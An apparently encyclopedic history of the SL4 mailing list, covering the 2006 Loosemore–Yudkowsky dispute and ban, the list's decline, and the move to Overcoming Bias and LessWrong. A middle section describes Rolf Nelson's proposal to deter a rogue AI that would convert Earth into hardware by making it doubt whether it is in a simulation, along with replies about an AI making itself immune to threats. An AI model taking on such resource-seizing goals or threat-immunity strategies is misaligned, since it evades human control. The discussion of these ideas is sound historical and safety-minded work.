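Loosemore's dispute grew out of a thread called "Anti-singularity spam". On 3 May 2006 a subscriber, Bob Seidensticker, asked whether members should warn the public about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky replied that popular futurism was too far gone for him to repair and that he had "larger fish to fry". In the same thread he posted the part of his other chapter on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

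The standard example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent of the students chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

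Loosemore (2006) argued the same day, in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, that the students might have made no mistake. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers the choices "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller" probably means the second to exclude feminists. If the students read the question that way, their answer was reasonable. He accepted that this explanation needed testing and that somebody might already have tested it.

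He then took up an experiment that his explanation did not fit. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people. A separate group estimated the chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood, and gave a higher figure. Neither group saw the other's question, so neither could infer anything from the contrast. Loosemore suggested that the first group had not thought of earthquakes. That may well explain the students' mistake, but it was still a mistake, because a flood caused by an earthquake in California is also a flood in North America.

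After the technical points in his message, Loosemore asked whether an AI researcher whose "entire worldview" was built on probability would be able to see evidence against it, and concluded that "cognitive dissonance trumps rationality". He named nobody, but he was replying to Yudkowsky, and nearly all readers must have realized he meant him.

Yudkowsky called the proposal an "Old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experimenters had refuted long ago, and recommended two books. Loosemore replied that this missed his point. He said he had discussed such questions at length with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, and less extensively with Nick Chater, and had analysed Phil Johnson-Laird's work in 1987. He believed several other researchers would also agree with him, and argued that Yudkowsky could therefore hardly be presenting the mainstream view.

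Loosemore also described trying a related experiment on himself. He had to choose which of three strings of Rs and Gs, standing for the red and green faces of a die, was most likely to turn up in a series of throws. The second string contained the first, so the first had to be at least as likely, but he chose the second. He had noticed the proportions of the letters and missed the difference in length. He told the story sarcastically, as proof that a hurried reader is not necessarily stupid or irrational.

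On 25 August, nearly four months after the thread began, Yudkowsky seized on this. Choosing the string whose proportions look right was the standard result of the experiment, and psychologists called it judgement by representativeness. He argued that anyone who had read much of the literature would have recognised it. Loosemore had also presented the idea that such shortcuts might be useful parts of the mind as unorthodox, although researchers commonly held that they were useful and also produced errors. On that point, the two men disagreed more about what others had written than about the mind itself.

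Yudkowsky then checked two of the eleven researchers Loosemore had named, Oaksford and Johnson-Laird, and found no papers by either on heuristics and biases, the field in question. This was a small sample, particularly as Loosemore had mentioned Johnson-Laird as someone he disagreed with. The mistake about representativeness was much better evidence. Partway through, Yudkowsky stopped addressing Loosemore as "you" and began describing him to the other subscribers, calling him "rather ignorant and rather unaware of it". But he wrote that he would not say Loosemore was "bluffing", because Loosemore did not know that the field existed.

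### The ban

The next evening Loosemore sent a message headed "Part 9". In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), he reposted his message of 3 May almost unchanged, with a new title in a box of asterisks. The series had at least nine parts, which amounted to most of a normal day's mail on SL4, and it did not answer the criticism that he had not read the literature.

Loosemore could still post that evening, so the ban cannot have taken effect before then. Yudkowsky imposed it himself. People who later defended the ban and people who thought it excessive agree that he accused Loosemore of dishonesty as well as scientific error. According to one critic of the ban, Yudkowsky inferred that Loosemore was lying about being a cognitive scientist because Loosemore had failed to recognise a version of the Wason task, a famous reasoning test. This accusation was much more serious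 than the one in Yudkowsky's message of 25 August, in which he had attributed the same kind of ignorance to an honest lack of awareness.

The doubter thought the inference was poor because people forget obvious things in the middle of an argument, some cognitive scientists are incompetent, and Loosemore had volunteered that he did not teach graduate students, which an impostor would be unlikely to do. His later career also counts against the idea that he invented his background. By 2012 he was teaching mathematics and physical science at Wells College in New York State and had written a book chapter with Goertzel, though neither fact shows that he knew the literature on the conjunction fallacy.

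Subscribers' reactions are known mainly from recollections in 2012. One subscriber, who had read many of the emails at the time, remembered Loosemore as an undiplomatic critic whom Yudkowsky had dismissed as a "stupid troll" to avoid dealing with his arguments. He or she also remembered the list going quiet for months, probably out of disgust. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right but the ban was "more than a little bit disproportionate", noting that a different member had wasted other people's time for years over a point of mathematical logic without being removed. A third, who was sixteen at the time, had been unable to follow all the technical details but could not believe that Yudkowsky would lie so flagrantly.

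### The argument of 2012

Loosemore gave his account in 2012, during an online argument about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. He wrote that he had raised technical concerns about its approach to AI motivation in 2005 and 2006, and had met a series of attacks that ended in "a tirade of slanderous denunciations" and a ban. He called the institute's supporters a "cult-like community" that ruthlessly suppressed dissent. He also said that shortly before the ban he had offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, whom anyone could propose, and to abide by the verdict. He believed Yudkowsky banned him to prevent that.

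Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had argued the opposite that April. Loosemore had complained on Facebook that LessWrong had put his comments in the trash. Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted them down, which hid them behind a link without deleting them. He called the complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and compared it to the dishonesty in the messages that had led to the SL4 ban. His only evidence about 2006 was a link to the list's archive. Loosemore denied having been dishonest, and Muehlhauser later said that he regretted raising the subject.

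A third participant suggested that, whoever was more to blame, Yudkowsky had been more hostile to Loosemore than he usually was to critics, so the episode was poor evidence that the community suppressed dissent. Loosemore replied that derogatory remarks had preceded the episode and six years of attacks had followed it, so it was not an isolated incident.

The messages of 2006 support parts of each account. They show that Loosemore claimed more knowledge of the field than he had and that Yudkowsky was contemptuous of him in public, but not that Loosemore lied. In 2012, someone who read the surviving debate concluded that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but seemed "somewhat dishonest", or at least extremely imprecise. Only dishonesty could justify the accusation against him.

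The offer of an outside expert seems to have been real, because a commenter who thought it obnoxious also described it. It came shortly before the ban but may not have caused it, since the quarrel about his expertise came shortly before too and is enough to explain Yudkowsky's anger. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had himself asked four mailing lists for outside opinions on his treatment of Hibbard, but he asked only about fair quotation and did not leave it to anyone else to decide who was right about AI.

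Loosemore's summary is also misleading about the final quarrel. The argument in the messages of May and August was about how to interpret psychology experiments, though he had also criticised the institute's ideas on AI motivation. He connected the two by suggesting that faith in probability would blind an AI researcher. The ban therefore did remove a critic of the institute's approach, but it did not follow directly from a debate about how to design an AI's goals.

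His accounts of what happened next differ slightly. In one, Yudkowsky forbade members to discuss Loosemore; in the other, he ended discussion of the topic. Closing a topic was an ordinary use of a moderator's powers. Forbidding members to discuss Loosemore, who could no longer reply, might have spared him further insults, but it would also have stopped anyone from questioning the ban.

Hibbard's case supports the third participant's view. He had attacked the institute's central document, accused its supporters of contempt for democracy and quarrelled with Yudkowsky over a forthcoming book, yet he was still posting three years after he began. If the moderators had removed people simply for dissenting, they would have removed him first. But his experience does not excuse Loosemore's ban. A single ban can also discourage other critics, particularly when the list's owner imposes it on someone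 who has been arguing with him.

### Whether the ban followed the rules

Loosemore's posts were on topic, since the chapter was about how people misjudge global risks and the thread was about predictions of the future. He was also responding, at a level well above the basics, to material that Yudkowsky had posted. Under the "topic focus" rule, a moderator could have told both men to stop once the argument became repetitive, and could have removed Loosemore if he kept reposting old messages after a warning. But the reasons given for the ban in the 2012 accounts concern his honesty and competence, not the volume of his mail.

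The ban fits the 1999 charter of the Singularitarian list, which allowed removal for bad reasoning, better than it fits the SL4 moderators' published warnings about subject matter. Dishonesty would be a reasonable ground for removal on almost any list, even without a written rule, but proving it takes more than showing that someone failed to recognise an experiment.

The procedure was worse than the rule. In the 2002 warning about politics, the moderator had separated his orders from his opinions. In August 2006 Yudkowsky was the offended party, judged the scientific question and imposed the penalty. One commenter in 2012 thought that neither side had distinguished itself, but that an honourable person would refuse such power over an opponent, or at least not use it. The Extropians' 1998 procedure would have let Loosemore appeal to a panel of members. On SL4, another moderator could have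 made the decision, even without an outside expert.

Loosemore's removal from SL4 is the only one in these disputes for which a name, date and reason survive. He based his charge of suppression on his own treatment and named no other member whom Yudkowsky had expelled. This suggests bans were rare, but a moderator could unsubscribe someone without announcing it, which would leave no message in the archive.

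## Decline and the move to blogs, 2006 to 2011

When Yudkowsky banned Loosemore in August 2006, SL4 was busier than ever, with about eleven messages a day. Less than five years later, a subscriber proposed closing the list because hardly anyone still wrote to it.

### Overcoming Bias

Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality, in November 2006. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first post to about the 20th and lists 21 contributors from an early copy of the site. Several had written for the Extropians or SL4, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney, Sandberg and Peter McCluskey. Others were academics, such as the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would have been unlikely to join a list on SL4's subjects.

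After withdrawing from SL4 to work on AI safety, Yudkowsky made less progress than he wanted, according to LessWrong. He decided to teach people the reasoning skills the work required until a community could keep finding and training researchers while he returned to his own research. SL4 was a poor place to do this because its members were supposed to know the basics already, and he now wanted to teach clear thinking from the beginning to anyone who would read him.

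He wrote for the blog almost every day, in short essays rather than book-length drafts. On 3 November 2007 he posted "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)", and the next day "Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound", each a four- or five-minute read. GreaterWrong (2007), which presents LessWrong's archive in a different format, shows 68 comments on the first and 105 on the second, or 173 in total. Even when SL4 was busiest, its members took about sixteen days to post that many messages. However, readers may have added some of the comments years later, after the essays moved to LessWrong.

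The essays also reached people who had no interest in the Singularity. On 28 March 2007 the economist Bryan Caplan quoted Yudkowsky on the blog EconLog, probably for the first time. SL4's archive was also public, but an economist had little reason to look through it.

In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". The question had come up on the Extropians list in 1998 and on SL4 in 2003, but Yudkowsky, SL4's founder, was now conducting his main argument about the list's main subject on the blog. The two men wrote a long series of posts, with guest contributions from Shulman and James Miller. The Singularity Institute, under its later name, collected the posts in a book that links each chapter to the original post and its comments.

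### What members still discussed on SL4

The list still produced new ideas. Rolf Nelson proposed one that people went on citing, which was to deter a rogue AI by making it doubt whether its surroundings were real. He imagined an AI whose only goal was to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places, and which was about to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware to do it. If people had committed beforehand to simulating such AIs later, with the help of a friendly AI, the rogue AI would have to consider that it might be in a simulation with its makers watching. Nelson thought the probability that this would work was low but not zero.

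Other members, including one who called himself Norman Noman, replaced the threat in the proposal with a kind of bargain, in which friendly and rogue AIs all simulate one another and cooperate. A LessWrong user later wrote that Nelson's version "fell a few steps short of making sense" and that the new one did make sense, at least in cartoon form, though he was unsure whether the world worked that way.

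SL4 members had done the early work of improving the idea, but people who wanted to test it later did so on LessWrong. One user objected that a rogue AI could make itself incapable of understanding threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would see that it had already done this and that threatening it would be useless. Another user replied that this defence requires every AI to ignore threats from everyone, even from opponents it considers irrational, and asked why anyone should expect that.

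### LessWrong

The domain name of LessWrong, the site that replaced SL4, was registered on 10 December 2008, and a trial version opened on 26 February 2009. Yudkowsky announced that he, Hanson and "Nick" had revised some of their plans and were waiting for now to see whether the site was stable and what would happen to the tone of the comments "once threading and voting is enabled". Ordinary users could write posts from 5 March. The site started with Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias, which became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says that some of the new site's users came to it through SL4.

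LessWrong initially banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, a ban that Rice mentions among the events still missing from the timeline. SL4 therefore had little competition from LessWrong on its main topics for a while, but this did not revive the list.

Wei Dai had been a regular on both older lists and in January 1998 had founded the "everything" list, where members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. On 14 March 2010 he told its members, in *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai, 2010), that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. He had gone there to reach a different audience, and had written nine posts on decision theory, probability and related subjects. He came to prefer the format because readers could vote on posts and comments, the threads were easier to follow, and members held one another to fairly strict standards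 of clarity and logic.

He also warned that newcomers had to do some reading before posting, and particularly before arguing. LessWrong expected them to know about Bayesian reasoning and the research on biases, and had a page on where to learn about both, whereas SL4 had sent beginners elsewhere.

John Mikes replied on the everything list the next morning that he had found Yudkowsky's writing frightening, long and exciting, but the discussion below it "mediocre", especially with a score attached to each comment.

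### The proposal to close the list

On 13 March 2011 the writer Gwern Branwen proposed on the SL4 list that it be formally closed. He considered the list long defunct and described the proposal as overdue cleanup. "There's no shame in shutting down the list", he wrote. He wanted someone to put all the emails into a single file for posterity and then switch off the mailing program.

He described the response as mixed and muted. Two months later he sent a second email comparing SL4's activity with that of the Extropians' successor list, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong, and the discussion of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that Yudkowsky had been publishing in instalments since February 2010. He found LessWrong about a thousand times more active than SL4.

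That figure shows how far SL4 had declined. If the list had still been receiving 340 messages a month, as it did around its peak, LessWrong would have needed 340,000 comments a month, or more than eleven thousand a day. That is hard to believe, since according to a user in 2010 the site's moderators could still police it by hand. If LessWrong was receiving ten thousand comments a month, SL4 was receiving ten messages. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in substance, because a comment may be a single line while a message like Wilson's of 2004 ran to several pages, but SL4 would not look healthy even after adjusting for length.

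Branwen told the list that he could keep posting statistics indefinitely, but that repeating them would not persuade anyone who was already unmoved. He promised to stay for a month to discuss whatever remained and then unsubscribe, "voting with my feet". He also posted the news on LessWrong, joking that it was almost by definition spam there, since anyone who cared would still be subscribed to SL4. He left when the month was up, and reported that the list had carried only "spam of varying degrees of spamness" since his last email.

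### Why the list declined

SL4's traffic was still growing in the first half of 2006, so conditions that had existed on the list for years by then cannot alone have started the decline, though they may have sped it up.

In the discussion of Branwen's post, one LessWrong user blamed "trivial inconveniences", small obstacles that put people off far more than they should, such as the need to subscribe. The user had been willing to subscribe to SL4 but believed that many potential readers were not, and so had commented on Overcoming Bias instead. Subscribing had taken the same effort since 2000, when it did not stop the list from growing, but it began to matter once writers could reach a larger audience elsewhere.

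People still joined other mailing lists during the move to blogs. On 3 April 2010 a newcomer calling himself Skeletori sent the everything list a long argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion, saying he wanted to put it "somewhere where knowledgeable people could comment". He had several serious replies within two days. SL4 existed for just this sort of message, but he had joined a different list to discuss the Singularity.

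Branwen thought that inconvenience had been more of a problem on Overcoming Bias. His complaints about SL4 were too little moderation, too few links and too much repetition. He suggested that someone compile a categorised "best of SL4", and said he might do it himself if he ever finished a similar project on the archives of a mailing list about the Japanese cartoon *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. Members could link to old messages, since the archive gave each one its own web address, but SL4 had no agreed summary of its old debates that they could point to instead of having them again. Yudkowsky's essays served that purpose on LessWrong.

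Repetition probably harmed the list slowly. It is worst for the longest-standing members, who also write the best answers. New subscribers could have kept traffic up for years, so its rise in 2005 does not prove that the list was healthy. But repetition does not explain why the decline began when it did.

Branwen complained that moderation was weak, while Loosemore complained that Yudkowsky suppressed dissent. Both could be right, since an owner may treat one opponent harshly and do little about routine mail, particularly once he is busy writing an essay a day for another site. If so, the weak moderation was partly a result of Yudkowsky's departure. By 2011 the list had a spam problem that an attentive moderator could have dealt with.

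Yudkowsky's earlier, partial withdrawal had not reduced the amount of mail. But from November 2006 he published his best work on a public blog, Overcoming Bias. The blog was a better place for members to read him or argue with him, and several of the other people they most wanted to talk to had gone there too. Worley remembers the community being "in a lull" before Overcoming Bias began, although SL4 was busiest at about that time, by message count. He was probably judging by how much Yudkowsky wrote.

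LessWrong's later history also suggests that the writers mattered more than the software. The site had votes, threads and a reading list, and nobody needed to subscribe. Yet its activity fell from a peak in 2011–13 to a low in 2016–17, according to LessWrong. One user later argued that communities form around the few people who can write both a lot and well, and that LessWrong declined because Yudkowsky stopped being active and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander moved to his own blog. Another user blamed the site's norms for driving people away. The first explanation also fits SL4, where the rules hardly changed between the list's growth and its decline.

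The general appeal of blogs is a weaker explanation, because SL4's parent list survived them. After technical trouble, members of the Extropians list moved it to a new system and renamed it extropy-chat. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers 256,000 messages from both lists over twenty years. The successor list accounts for 126,000 of these over about twelve years, or nearly 900 a month. That is less than half the Extropians' rate in 2000, but well over twice SL4's peak rate. The Extropians also lost readers to the web, but their list had never depended as heavily on one writer as SL4 had.

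Loosemore's ban could also have started the decline. It came three months before Overcoming Bias launched, and one subscriber remembered the list going quiet for months afterwards. If that memory is accurate, the list was already declining when Yudkowsky moved to the blog, and his move kept it from recovering. Monthly message counts for autumn 2006 would show whether the decline began before he moved. Either way, something Yudkowsky did in the second half of 2006 started the decline. The effort of subscribing, the repetition and the weak moderation then gave people reasons not to come back.

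### Moderators and votes

LessWrong had moderators, as SL4 did, but left most of the judging to readers, who voted each comment up or down. By default the software collapsed any comment that scored below −3, though readers could expand it or change the threshold. This was close to the collaborative filtering that Yudkowsky had told the Extropians in 1999 he wanted.

Voting on LessWrong spared readers from bad posts even when it did not stop the people writing them. Branwen recalled one SL4 member whose misunderstandings of basic computer science had been "incredibly frustrating". The same man later wrote on LessWrong, where readers voted him down heavily. Another user remarked that low scores and critical replies did not stop such people from writing copiously and confidently. But LessWrong folded low-scoring comments into a single line, whereas every SL4 subscriber had received the whole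 message by email.

Loosemore considered it a form of censorship. In April 2012 he complained about the hiding of his comments on an essay in which, he said, Yudkowsky had misunderstood the philosopher David Chalmers's argument about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically like us but have no consciousness. Replies were mixed at first. Then Yudkowsky took an interest in the old thread, and in less than a day, by Loosemore's account, votes had hidden all of his contributions. Chalmers then joined the thread and agreed that Yudkowsky had got the argument wrong, but readers did not hide Chalmers's comments.

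Muehlhauser saw this as proof that LessWrong's users did not punish disagreement. They had valued what Chalmers wrote, and had often voted up Muehlhauser's own criticisms of Yudkowsky. It could equally show that they were readier to accept a correction from Chalmers, a famous philosopher, than from Loosemore, whom Yudkowsky had once banned. Loosemore may also have been ruder, or argued less well. The scores do not show which explanation is right.

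He compared the votes to members of Congress shouting so loudly that nobody can hear a colleague. He granted that people could debate whether this was censorship, but thought many would call it a sinister kind. Another user replied that anyone could still read a folded comment with one click, that nothing decided on LessWrong was binding, and that there were plenty of other places to talk. The user also accepted that a community has to weigh its freedom to choose its subjects against the danger of becoming an echo chamber.

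The comparison with Congress is too strong, since shouting destroys a speech while a low score leaves a comment intact. Loosemore had a better point about how downvotes affect the person who receives them. Will Newsome, a regular whose comments readers sometimes hid, estimated that over 95 per cent of his own comments escaped downvotes, but that contributors who had about a quarter of theirs voted down usually ended up leaving. Only a moderator could remove someone from SL4, whereas on LessWrong many anonymous downvotes could drive a person away, with nobody to appeal to.

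Users could also abuse the votes. According to Rice, the moderators banned one user in July 2014 for harassing others with mass downvotes and another in December 2015 for downvoting in retaliation, and the site suspended all downvoting in December 2016.

LessWrong's moderators could also delete posts. The best-known case came in July 2010, when Yudkowsky removed a post by Roko, who had proposed the fifth shock level earlier that year, because it contained an idea about future AIs that Yudkowsky called dangerous to publish. One user thought that deleting posts on such grounds made LessWrong's members look like "paranoid nutjobs". The same user wrote that "from what I understand" the real reason was the harm the post might do to the community, because Yudkowsky had seen similar things happen on SL4, but declined to say what those things were. This is hearsay, and others in the discussion, including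 some who had read the post, believed that Yudkowsky had removed it because he thought the idea was dangerous.

Another participant argued that voting weakened the case for deleting anything. If readers vote a bad post down and the site doesn't promote it, few people see it and it does little harm. This is a good argument about posts that are merely bad, but it is less convincing about a post that people regard as forbidden, since a low score would hardly keep curious readers away.

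### The archive

Branwen's proposal worried people who cared more about the old messages than about the list. One LessWrong user did not mind if defunct forums stopped accepting posts, but asked him to find a way to keep the archives online so that people could still link to individual messages. Another saw no reason to do anything, because the archive consisted of plain web pages that did not need a working list.

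Branwen answered that somebody would still have to pay at least eight dollars a year for the domain name. He wanted the messages to last until 2070, by which time the total would have passed $600, and he doubted that Yudkowsky would pay it. He guessed that the site would be gone by 2030. The Internet Archive had SL4's messages only up to February 2009, so in May 2011 Branwen downloaded all of the list's messages and put a copy online.

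Dai offered to import the messages into Google Groups, which he expected to survive for the foreseeable future, and to do the same for the Extropians list. He needed the original emails as a mailbox file to do this. His own collection went back only to 2002, and Branwen's copy consisted of web pages that Dai would have had to turn back into emails. Dai had asked Yudkowsky for the original file a few years earlier and received no reply.

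SL4's own site still worked ten years later, but it was awkward to read. In August 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered in *SL4 in more legible format* to pay someone for a more convenient copy, such as a single file. One reader wrote a short program that fetched every message and joined them into a 128-megabyte web page. The page crashed one browser and made another very slow, and the reader admitted that clicking through the messages one at a time might be no worse. Another reader mentioned an existing program that could convert such pages into a mailbox file, the format Dai had wanted in 2011.

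The Extropians' messages have since become much easier to use. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lets visitors search by author, thread or topic, explains old jargon when they point at a word, and offers stored copies of pages whose links no longer work.

Dai's website also had a copy of the SL4 archive as of November 2025, where Wilson's 2004 message has its own page under its old number. The copy would preserve the text if the original site disappeared, but existing links to that site would still break. Years of LessWrong posts, including Muehlhauser's about the Loosemore ban, cite SL4 messages by their original addresses, which will work only as long as someone keeps paying for the domain.
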